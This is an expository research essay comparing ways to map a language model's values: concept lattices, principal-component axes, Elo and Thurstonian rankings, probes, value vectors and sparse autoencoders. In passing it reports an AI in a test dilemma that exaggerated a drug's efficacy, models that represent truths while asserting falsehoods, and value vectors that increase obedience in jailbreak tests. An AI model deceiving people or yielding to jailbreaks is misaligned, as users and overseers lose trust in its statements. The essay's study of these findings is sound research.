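| Candor vs. Execution | intellectual honesty, honesty | results orientation, optimization |

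A value can contribute to several axes, so the objection that a tree gives each value only one parent doesn't apply to axes. Accommodation contributes strongly to both Deference and Brevity, and transparency to both Rigor and Candor.

Anthropic describes the method as "dimensionality reduction" and leaves the details to an appendix. The best-known technique of this kind is *principal component analysis*, which may or may not be the one used here. It subtracts the average from each column and finds the direction along which the rows vary most:

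$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_{g \in G} (w \cdot x_g)^2,$$

where $x_g$ is the adjusted row for conversation $g$. The entries of $w_1$ are the weights of the values on the first axis, and $w_1 \cdot x_g$ is the conversation's position. The second axis is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

The researchers also controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. Without these controls, a model that people happened to use more for relationship advice might look warmer than it is. Likewise, a lattice of the raw table might contain a rule that one value implies another only because both are common in the same kind of task. The nearest equivalent to a control would be a separate table for each task, or the three-way table described earlier with tasks as conditions. Either would leave fewer conversations supporting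 each rule.

The axes make models easy to compare. Opus 4.7 lies 0.24 standard deviations from the overall average towards Caution and 0.23 towards Depth. Sonnet 4.6 lies 0.17 towards Warmth and 0.14 towards Deference. These differences are small. Even the widest gap, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on Deference vs. Caution, is only 0.38 standard deviations. If positions follow a bell curve with about the same spread for each model, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

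Anthropic points out that the profiles match what users and its own staff think of the models. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that Anthropic had already described its models in these terms, so the match is not an independent check. The labels were also assigned by Sonnet 4.6, one of the models being compared.

### Scores from choices

Neither the tree nor the axes show which value takes priority. For that, researchers make models choose.

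*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of 3,000 dilemmas written with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI system that monitors research finds that another AI has exaggerated how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this would be truthful, but sick children might then lose access to the drug. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also identified the values behind each action, using 16 categories based on principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. When a model chooses an action, this counts as a win for the values behind it over those behind the rejected action.

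Chiu and colleagues turn the results into *Elo ratings*, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard version, the expected score of value $A$ against value $B$ depends on the difference between their ratings, and each result moves the ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising it was:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose truthfulness has a rating of 1,600, protection has 1,500, and $K$ is 32. Truthfulness then has an expected score of 0.64. If the model reports the exaggeration, truthfulness gains 11.5 points. If it stays silent, truthfulness loses 20.5. Protection moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

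All the leading models that Chiu and colleagues tested ranked privacy first or second. They differed over care, which was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratings also correlated with behaviour outside the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those with a higher rating for privacy tended to score better on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests (rank correlation 0.51), while those with a higher rating for care tended to score worse (−0.48). These are only correlations, and models from the same developer aren't fully independent cases, but nobody has yet shown that a lattice of a model's values predicts anything similar.

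Most actions have several values behind them, which makes it harder to assign credit. In one of the dilemmas, care and protection supported playing down the risks of another AI system, while protection, professionalism and truthfulness supported reporting them. If the model reports the risks, professionalism is credited with a win that may be due to truthfulness, and protection is on both sides. These errors should average out over many dilemmas if the combinations of values vary enough. But if professionalism nearly always accompanies truthfulness, its rating will tend to rise and fall with that of truthfulness. A lattice could help, because an implication such as "truthfulness implies professionalism" in the labels of the actions would show that the dilemmas can't separate the two.

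Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning only one value to each option, though they acknowledge that this is a simplification. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and calculated a *winning rate* for each pair of top-level values:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{times the model prefers } i \text{ to } j}{\text{dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ both occur}}, \qquad R_i = \tfrac{1}{3}(R_{ij} + R_{ik} + R_{il}).$$

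The overall rate $R_i$ is the average of a value's pairwise rates against the other three values. If a model favours honesty over warmth in 14 of 20 dilemmas, over caution in 4 of 10 and over autonomy in 22 of 40, honesty's pairwise rates are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.55, and its overall rate is 0.55. All three models had their lowest overall rate for "Benevolence & Connection", and all three favoured "Exploration & Growth" over it.

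Pairwise win rates contain more information than each value's overall win rate. Suppose honesty beats warmth 70% of the time, warmth beats caution 70% of the time, and caution beats honesty 70% of the time. Each value then averages 50% against the other two, the same as if the model had no preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They used 500 such outcomes and 23 models. In their *Thurstonian* model, each outcome has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

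$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2.$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two means, $s$ is their combined spread, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure drops to 69%. Researchers fit the means and variances by comparing these probabilities with observed choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) takes its method from Mazeika and colleagues. It has ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, so seven choices of $x$ out of ten give an estimate of 0.7.

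A single scale of this kind can fit well only if the choices are reasonably consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Saving more members of the same group should also have a higher utility, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number saved and the utility. However, it also reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour, so a consistent scale doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

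Utilities can also show how much more a model prefers one thing to another. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A concept lattice has no equivalent of this exchange rate. But these utilities are assigned to outcomes, so inferring values such as fairness from them takes a further step.

The most direct test of a value ranking is whether it predicts choices that weren't used to make it. Tim, in *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, ranked 3,302 values with a *Bradley–Terry* model, a close relative of Elo in which

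$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

The data came from a stress test of the written rules that AI companies give their models. For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" had −3.41, so dramatic craft should win 99.9% of the time on a neutrally worded question. For GPT-4.1-mini, the difference was only 1.73, so it should win 85% of the time. Tim repeatedly fitted the strengths to 90% of the questions and predicted the results for the rest. These predictions were 88.1% accurate for Grok-4 but only 62.4% accurate for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. A single ranking therefore describes some models much better than others.

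Tim also notes that the method assumes preferences don't depend on context. Forced choices may hide such dependence, since *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that many models mostly stop choosing when they can answer "it depends".

### The six replies without a lattice

Clustering and principal component analysis both work on the table of six invented replies, so they can be compared directly with the lattice. The two-cluster split with the smallest total squared distance (2.67) puts r1, r2 and r3 in one cluster and r4, r5 and r6 in the other. The second cluster contains all the warm replies. Reply r6 is also honest and respects autonomy. It differs from r3 only in its warmth, but the two are in different clusters. In the lattice, r6 belongs both with the warm replies and with r2 and r3.

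The same thing happens when one builds a tree of the four values from their crosses. The column for honesty differs from the columns for caution and autonomy in two replies each. Honesty is equally close to both, but joining the closest pair first means pairing it with only one of them.

The first principal component of the table has weights of −0.54 for honesty, −0.54 for caution, 0 for autonomy and 0.64 for warmth. It runs from honest, cautious replies to warm ones, much like Anthropic's axis from Rigor to Warmth, and captures 58% of the variation. The replies have the following positions on this axis.

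| Reply | Values | Position on the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | honesty, caution | −0.86 |
| r2 | honesty, caution, autonomy | −0.86 |
| r3 | honesty, autonomy | −0.32 |
| r6 | honesty, autonomy, warmth | 0.32 |
| r4 | autonomy, warmth | 0.86 |
| r5 | warmth | 0.86 |

Reducing each reply to a single number greatly simplifies the data, but it loses two things that the lattice keeps. The first is the direction of the relation between values. Every cautious reply is honest, but only half of the honest replies are cautious. The axis gives honesty and caution the same weight, so it shows only that they tend to go together. The second is the difference between having both kinds of value and having neither. Reply r6 is near the middle of the axis because its honesty and warmth nearly cancel out, and a reply with none of the four values would be in almost the same place, at 0.22.

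This also matters for the real axes. The Decoder reports that two of the four, Depth vs. Brevity and Candor vs. Execution, aren't true opposites, because values from both ends could appear in the same conversation. A conversation in the middle of one of these axes might show many values from both ends or few from either.

The methods also lead to different predictions. Suppose a new reply is honest and warm, and the labeller hasn't yet checked whether it respects autonomy. The lattice's second rule implies that it does. The cluster of warm replies suggests a probability of two-thirds, since two of its three members respect autonomy. Autonomy has no weight on the first axis, so the best guess there is its overall frequency, which is also two-thirds. The kind but frank reply about a poem, r7, was honest and warm but didn't respect autonomy, so the lattice's prediction, which rested on r6 alone,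 was wrong. The other two predictions were more sensible, but r7 wouldn't have stood out in either method, because it falls among the warm replies and has the same position as r6 on the axis.

No ranking of the four kinds described above can be calculated from the six replies, because none of them records a choice.

### Averages and the remaining 85%

Random mistakes have little effect on an average taken over many conversations, and each model in Anthropic's study had about 103,000. If these were independent, chance would typically shift a model's average position by about 0.003 standard deviations, so a difference of 0.24 can't plausibly be luck. Exact rules don't benefit in the same way, because each extra conversation is another chance for a labelling mistake to break a rule.

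But averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If Sonnet 4.6 labels warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, adding a million conversations won't correct the error. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but, according to The Decoder, doesn't rule out some remaining bias. The same error would affect a lattice made from these labels.

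The four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If the 339 values had equal variances and were unrelated to one another, any four axes would capture only about 1.2%, so these axes reflect a real pattern. A defender of lattices can point out that they still leave out 85%, but much of that may be noise, such as a labeller marking "warmth" in one conversation and only "encouragement" in another that is just as warm.

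Some of the detail that the axes leave out is probably not noise. Methods based on variation give little weight to rare values unless the analyst rescales the columns. In the 2025 study, helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of conversations, which gives it a variance of about 0.18, while a value found in 0.04% has a variance of 0.0004. A rare value that always came with the same two others would barely affect the axes, but the lattice would show the pattern as an implication, with its support stated. This could matter a good deal for safety, because some of the values most important to detect are rare. Huang and colleagues used uncommon, undesirable values to find possible *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Occasional labelling mistakes can most easily outnumber correct labels when a value is rare, so a rule about rare values would need checking by hand.

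The methods can also be combined. The two ends of the Warmth vs. Rigor axis are labelled with eight values in total, including positive framing, encouragement, accuracy and transparency. A lattice of these eight values could have at most 256 concepts, however many conversations were used to build it. It could show whether encouraging replies nearly always use positive framing. It could also show how many replies are both encouraging and accurate, which the axis places near the middle along with replies that are neither.

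## The case for reading values from a model's internals

Lattices, clusters and rankings all start from what a model writes or chooses, but different values can lead to the same words. Suppose r5, the invented reply that expresses only warmth, is praise for a clumsy poem. The model could write the same praise because it judged the poem good, or because it recognised the faults and put warmth ahead of honesty. To tell such cases apart, researchers look at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while it reads the prompt and writes the reply.

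Different ways of asking also bring out different values. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote their own answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in all eight pairwise comparisons, and wrote about legal options and safety in its own answer.

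Chetvergov and colleagues converted each kind of answer into an ordering of the ten values in Schwartz's theory. Across the 17 configurations with complete data, the ordering from ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with the ordering from choices, but only 0.43 with the ordering from free answers. Part of the drop may come from how the five automatic scorers labelled the free answers. Two of them agreed with a third scorer on the main value in fewer than one in three answers.

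Activations can also contain information that never appears in the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes several examples. Azaria and Mitchell found that a model's internal states tracked whether a statement was true even when the model confidently asserted a falsehood, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models sometimes hold a fact internally without producing it. These examples concern facts, but if values behave the same way, a lattice of expressed values would omit any value the model represents without expressing.

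### Probes and value vectors

A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects an attribute from activations. If $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the attribute is present. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to examples with known labels. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and $b$ sets the point along it where a "no" becomes a "yes".

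Outsiders can fit a probe only if they can download the model's weights or the developer gives them its activations. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each point on an answer scale, across 242 questionnaire items. These probabilities give more information than the chosen answers alone and don't require access to activations.

*Model vs. User* (2026) trained linear probes for Schwartz's ten values and reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, so a random text with the value scores higher than a random text without it at least 82% of the time. The F1 score was only about 0.6. If precision and recall were equal, about four in ten of the probe's crosses would be wrong, and about four in ten of the correct crosses would be missing. Such a probe can track drift over a long conversation, which is how *Model vs. User* uses it, but few exact implications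 would hold in a formal context built from its crosses.

High accuracy can also mislead. *GYROval* (2026) reports that a probe of the model Gemma-2-9B placed items on an axis from obedient to emancipative values with 96.7% accuracy, getting 58 of 60 right. But 54 of the items had the same label, so always giving that label would have been nearly as accurate. On an axis from sacred to secular values, the probe's accuracy was lower, at 93.3%, but it improved much more on always giving the most common label, with 56 right against 38. Both accuracies come from the layer where the probe did best, so they are slightly inflated.

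Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for directions in a simpler way. They took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer them. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies into those that expressed a given value and those that didn't. The *value vector* is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

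$$v = \frac{1}{|R_{\text{exp}}|}\sum_{r \in R_{\text{exp}}} \bar{a}(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R_{\text{unexp}}|}\sum_{r \in R_{\text{unexp}}} \bar{a}(r),$$

where $\bar{a}(r)$ is the average activation over the words of reply $r$. When Han and colleagues added this vector to a model's activations, the model expressed the value more strongly. Vectors from English replies also worked in other languages, so they don't just encode a few English words.

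The vectors of the ten values also reproduced the pattern in Schwartz's theory, which arranges the values in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. This is evidence of structure inside the model, but unlike a lattice, a circle doesn't show whether one value implies another. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) comes closer to showing such dependencies by representing causal relations among values as a directed graph, which it uses to steer models.

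How an analyst elicits a value affects the resulting vector. Han and colleagues extracted a second set of vectors from replies the model wrote when instructed to prioritise the value. These overlapped with the first set but had a component that made the model more obedient to instructions in general, even in jailbreaking tests. An analyst who instructs a model to be cautious and then looks for a caution vector may therefore find one that mixes caution with obedience.

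### Present or used

A probe can find information that doesn't influence what the model does. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo and Pan (2026) studied AI agents that choose actions over several steps. By "value" they mean an action's expected future reward, not a moral value. They could read from the activations which available action had the higher value, even where the agent preferred a worse one. An honesty probe might likewise respond while the model writes a flattering reply.

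A probe may also detect only what the model has just written in its reply. Chetvergov and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt, at the first word of the decision, over the whole decision and at its last word. Probes worked better on the completed decision than on the prompt alone. A probe that works only at the end of a reply may give the analyst no more information than the text does, so the activations at the end of the prompt are more interesting.

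Changing a model's activations is a better way than reading them to test whether the model uses a value vector. Han and colleagues' steering experiments show that value vectors can influence replies. But adding a vector may push a model into a state it rarely reaches by itself. To test whether the model ordinarily relies on a vector, researchers would remove it from the activations where it is already present and see whether the replies change.

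### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

With one probe for each value, the answers form a table of crosses, which is a formal context. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, by Bo Xiong, develops this connection for ordinary concepts. Its data come from WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things. In each of five domains, GPT-4o proposed yes/no attributes, such as "can fly" for animals, and decided which terms had them. A term's vector $v_g$ is the average of a model's last-layer activations over the term and its synonyms.

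For each attribute $m$, Xiong computes a direction that separates the terms with the attribute from those without it:

$$\ell_m = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of the two groups, $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe how the vectors vary within each group, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The last bracket is a difference in averages, like Han and colleagues' value vector. The matrix in front reduces the weight of directions in which terms vary a lot within the groups. A term gets a cross when its position along the resulting direction is at or above the threshold $\tau_m$, which lies halfway between the two groups' average positions.

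Geometrically, each threshold is a flat boundary that cuts the space into two *half-spaces*, one for "yes" and one for "no". A set of attributes $Y$ corresponds to the region where all the "yes" half-spaces overlap:

$$R(Y) = \{v : v \cdot \ell_m \ge \tau_m \text{ for all } m \in Y\}.$$

Adding an attribute to $Y$ can only shrink the region, just as adding a value to an intent can only remove replies from the extent. Xiong proves that the resulting crosses form a concept lattice, but any yes/no table forms one, so the evidence has to come from the tests.

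Xiong also proves that if the directions are linearly independent, one can shift the vectors so that every boundary passes through the origin. Independence also means that every combination of "yes" and "no" has its own region, including one for replies that are cautious and dishonest. The boundaries allow such replies, so if caution implies honesty in the table, it is because none of the replies fell in that region. An activation lattice of this kind therefore depends on the choice of prompts as much as an output lattice does.

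To compare two concepts directly, Xiong gives each a *profile* $\pi$, which lists its average position along every attribute direction, scaled to a total length of 1. The score for "$A$ is a kind of $B$" is

$$\text{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_{m} \varphi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_{m} \varphi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \log(1 + e^z).$$

The function $\varphi$ gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in $B$, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly $A$ has each of them. Suppose the profile of honest replies is 1 for honesty and 0 for caution, and the profile of cautious replies is 0.71 for both. The score for "cautious replies are a kind of honest reply" is 0.67, and the score for the reverse is 0.62, so the order is correct. But the gap is narrow, and the score isn't a probability. No entry in a profile of length 1 can exceed 1, so the score can't exceed $\sigma(1)$,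 or about 0.73. The score for "honest replies are a kind of honest reply" is only 0.65, although every concept in a lattice includes itself.

### Tests on five WordNet domains

Xiong used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B to test whether directions and thresholds could recover GPT-4o's crosses, and whether inclusion scores could recover WordNet's hierarchy. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores among the three models, in per cent.

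| Domain | Terms | Attributes | F1 for crosses | F1 for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82–83 | 72–77 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82–83 | 57–71 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78–80 | 62–76 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 70–72 | 62–68 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74–75 | 61–70 |

Random guessing scored 45 to 50 for the crosses and 33 to 51 for the order. Xiong writes that the method consistently beat a simpler one, based on average vectors, at recovering the order. It did so in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. The exception was Mistral on plants, where the method scored 57.1 and the simpler one scored 60.5.

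The order scores probably overstate how well one could build a whole hierarchy. The test pairs seem to have been split evenly between true and false, because two of the random-guessing results have a precision of 25, a recall of 50 and an F1 of 33.3. Always giving the same answer produces exactly these figures when half of the pairs are true and the score is an average over both answers. True pairs are extremely rare in the full data, where the animal domain has 7,473 links from a term to its parent among about 54 million ordered pairs. A test that was right three times out of four would find about 5,600 of the links and also accept more than 13 million other pairs. Some of those would correctly link a term to a more distant ancestor, but most would be wrong. This would be less of a problem for Schwartz's ten values, which form only 90 ordered pairs.

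The score for crosses measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than with zoologists or botanists. GPT-4o and the tested models probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. People built WordNet's hierarchy, so the second test is more independent, although it still uses directions fitted to GPT-4o's attributes. Because the method fits directions to attributes it is given, it doesn't discover attributes. With value labels, it could test whether honesty has a direction, but it couldn't reveal that the model distinguishes two kinds of honesty that nobody had labelled.

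Values such as honesty and caution are probably more like attributes of events and thoughts than like "can fly", so the scores of 70 to 75 are the better guide. Larger models may do better. Xiong compared Llama-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that size helped much more in the two abstract domains than in the three physical ones. A bigger uncertainty is that all these tests used words and short phrases without context. Whether a reply is honest depends on the question and on what the model had reason to believe, and a vector for the word "honesty" doesn't include that information.

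### A contradiction in the meet formula

Xiong defines the meet of $A$ and $B$ in the standard way, as the region $R(Y_A \cup Y_B)$, where all the attributes of both concepts hold. But the formulas for profiles give the opposite result. For each attribute, they take the smaller of the two concepts' entries for the meet and the larger for the join. For example, in the lattice of the six invented replies, point 5 has the intent honesty and caution, and point 6 has honesty and autonomy. Writing 1 for an attribute in the intent and 0 for one outside it gives the following profiles.

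| | honesty | caution | autonomy | warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Point 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The meet of points 5 and 6 is point 8, which has honesty, caution and autonomy. Its row is the maximum of the rows for points 5 and 6. The minimum keeps only honesty, the one value they share, which is the intent of their join, point 2.

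The mix-up is understandable, because the minimum is the usual rule for "and" in fuzzy logic, where things can belong to a group to some degree. A reply belongs to two groups at once only as far as it belongs to the one it fits less well. This rule works for objects but not for profiles, which list attributes, because a more specific concept has fewer objects and more attributes. Xiong's own appendix has the correct rule, in which the join keeps the shared attributes.

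The tests of crosses and order don't use these two formulas, so the results in the table stand. The formulas matter for a third test, in which Xiong ranked candidates for the meet and join of 200 pairs of concepts per domain and did better than both baselines. The published examples suggest that the formulas may be misprinted in the paper but correct in the code. The join of "dog" and "wolf" includes general terms such as "canine" and "animal", and their meet includes specific ones such as "hound" and "puppy". But a meet should contain only things that belong to both concepts, and the meet of "horse" and "zebra" includes "pony" and "mustang", neither of which is a zebra. These meets look more like lists of similar words than intersections.

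### Lattices over neurons

An analyst who doesn't want to choose attributes in advance can use the network's own units. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) took images as objects and derived two attributes from each neuron in a network's last hidden layer, one for activations above a threshold and one for the rest. To see how much information survived the conversion to crosses, they assigned each image to its closest class, both before and after the conversion, and counted how often this matched the network's answer. The table shows six of the 24 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

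| Network | Activation function | Match with original numbers | Match with crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| MobileNetV1 | ReLU | 0.575 | 0.036 |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNetB7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

The original numbers reproduce almost every answer of ResNet152V2, and the crosses reproduce practically none. Hirth and Hanika attribute this to ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that "below the threshold" means little. Crosses from networks they trained with Tanh, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, did much better. On pictures of fruit and vegetables, the crosses from just 16 neurons matched the network at least 96% of the time, but one network's crosses could no longer separate a type of cherry from a plum. Distinctions between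 values could be lost in the same way, because a lattice built from activations lacks any information that the thresholds discard.

Hirth and Hanika note that their definitions would need substantial extension to cover transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) uses three-way concepts to turn networks into logical expressions, but only networks with a few inputs and a single layer of ReLU units.

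In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure by building a lattice from known attributes of image classes, then training a network to learn the general attributes in early layers and the specific ones in later layers. Their success shows that a network can learn a lattice its designers supply, but it is not evidence that networks form one without such training.

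### Sparse autoencoders as a source of attributes

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor attributes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations in terms of a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In its simplest form it computes

$$a = \max(0,\, Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Va + c,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $a$ contains the strengths of the features, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the entries in $a$ at zero. It needs no labels, so it might find a kind of deference or flattery that nobody had thought to put on a list. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it.

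*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats inputs as objects and features as attributes, with a cross wherever an input activates a feature. The closure of a group of inputs is the set of all inputs that activate every feature the group shares. If the closure is larger than the group, the available features can't pick out that group exactly.

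They tested this on 36 autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using human concepts whose hierarchy is beyond dispute. For example, the model processes text in pieces called *tokens*, and the tokens that start with "st" are a subset of those that start with "s". The exact definition was too strict to be useful, because in 96% of the nested pairs no suitable feature was active on every token of the larger concept. Zhang and colleagues instead matched each concept to the smallest feature that was active on at least 70% of its tokens. These are the results for 58,104 nested pairs.

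| Relation between the two features | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Nested in the same order as the human concepts | 0.8% |
| Nested in the reverse order | 0.4% |
| Both concepts matched the same feature | 39.4% |
| Neither feature inside the other | 29.3% |
| No suitable feature for at least one concept | 30.1% |

The features often differed slightly in meaning from the concepts they were matched to. A feature matched to a letter usually meant something like "this letter near the start", so tokens beginning with "tw" could end up under "w" instead of "t". Only 5% of the matches between a letter and a feature were close to exact. If a feature matched to caution actually meant something like "mentions a risk", a lattice of such features could show a clean order of topics rather than values.

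Starting from the features gave better results. When a feature lay inside another that was active on less than 1% of tokens, the second was a broader category of the first in 70% of cases, as "news media" is for "Reuters" and "CNN". However, 87% of the features that lay inside another were inside a very broad one, where this was true in only 3% of cases. The autoencoders contained a hierarchy that people could understand, but it differed from the one they had written down, and most of the inclusions were meaningless.

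The hierarchy also depended on how many features the autoencoder allowed to be active at once. In one series of autoencoders, with a limit of 40 features, the feature for a letter was active in 41% of the cases where a more specific feature was active. This rose to 91% with a limit of 160 and 99% with 640. These percentages are the confidence of the rule "specific feature implies general feature", so the rule can seem to fail or almost hold for the same language model, depending on a setting of the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues studied isolated tokens, mostly their spelling, so features for the values of whole replies might behave differently.

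Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of autoencoder on images. They linked a general feature to a specific one when the general one was usually active when the specific one was, which is again a partial rule with high confidence. They then used 500,000 further images to test whether the links behaved like a hierarchy, checking, for example, that the specific feature responded to a narrower range of images and that the strengths of the two features rose together.

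Most of the hierarchies had only two levels, and only one of the six types of autoencoder regularly produced more. Some groupings were sensible, such as chickens subdivided into roosters, hens and eggs. Others followed the language that the image model had learned from, such as a group for "pool" that contained both swimming pools and billiard tables. One type of autoencoder had a hierarchy built in, but the features meant to be more specific were often broader than their parents.

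The main obstacle was *absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces the general one. A feature for tennis might switch off when the one for tennis rackets switches on. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which the general feature stays on but weakens. Absorption occurs because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features. In a lattice of value features, it could hide a real implication. If a feature for "careful medical honesty" absorbed the general feature for honesty, the medical replies would look like counterexamples to "caution implies honesty".

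### Comparing an output lattice with an activation lattice

An analyst with access to a model's weights could build two lattices from the same replies, one from a labeller's crosses and one from crosses based on probes or features, and compare their rules. The meaning of any agreement would depend on how the analyst trained the probes. Han and colleagues, for instance, derived their vectors from GPT-4o-mini's labels of the replies. Probes trained on labels from the same labeller that filled in the first table would tend to reproduce its habits, including any habit of marking honesty whenever it marks caution.

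Agreement between the two tables would be more informative if the analyst trained the probes on different replies, with labels from a different labeller, and applied them to activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replies. A rule that held in both tables would then be unlikely to come from one labeller's reading of the text. To test whether the model is cautious because it is honest, the analyst could suppress the honesty direction and check whether caution also falls.

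When the output and activation tables disagree, the first explanation to consider is a poor probe. If 100 cautious replies are all honest but the honesty probe misses 40% of honest replies, the rule "caution implies honesty" has no exceptions in the output table and about 40 in the activation table, even though the model's values are the same. The analyst needs to know the probe's error rates, and should compare each rule's confidence in the two tables instead of checking whether it holds without exception.

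Disagreements too large for such errors to explain would be the most interesting result. If the labeller marks caution and the probe doesn't, the model may be adding a stock warning without the internal state that usually goes with caution. If the probe detects a value the labeller can't find in the text, the model may be representing that value without acting on it, as the agents in Luo and Pan's experiments did.

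The praise for the clumsy poem could be a case of this second kind. A probe for honesty might respond merely because the user asked for a frank opinion, so a probe for the poem's quality would be more useful. If that probe showed that the model had recognised the poem as bad, and the model criticised the poem once the analyst weakened the direction for warmth, this would be good evidence that warmth had taken priority over honesty in that reply.

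## The case that models have no fixed value hierarchy

A model might put warmth ahead of honesty when it praises a clumsy poem, but put honesty first when a system prompt casts it as a strict editor. Its ranking in one reply may therefore be poor evidence of its ranking in the next. Some researchers conclude that there is no single hierarchy to recover, from outputs or from activations, because the order of a model's values changes with the situation.

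*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues along these lines, comparing a model to a quantum system that holds several possible states until someone measures it. On this view, a model has absorbed many conflicting human outlooks from its training text, and the prompt determines which one appears in the reply. The analogy doesn't prove this, but the researchers also ran experiments.

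### Twelve conflicts from Schwartz's theory

Their method, Conflict-driven Value Probing, starts from the circle of ten values in Schwartz's theory. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence towards people one is close to, and universalism, a concern for all people and for nature). Pairing values from opposite sides gives nine conflicts between openness to change and conservation, and four between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The researchers dropped hedonism against security, because they considered hedonism to be mainly in tension with conformity and tradition, and kept the other 12.

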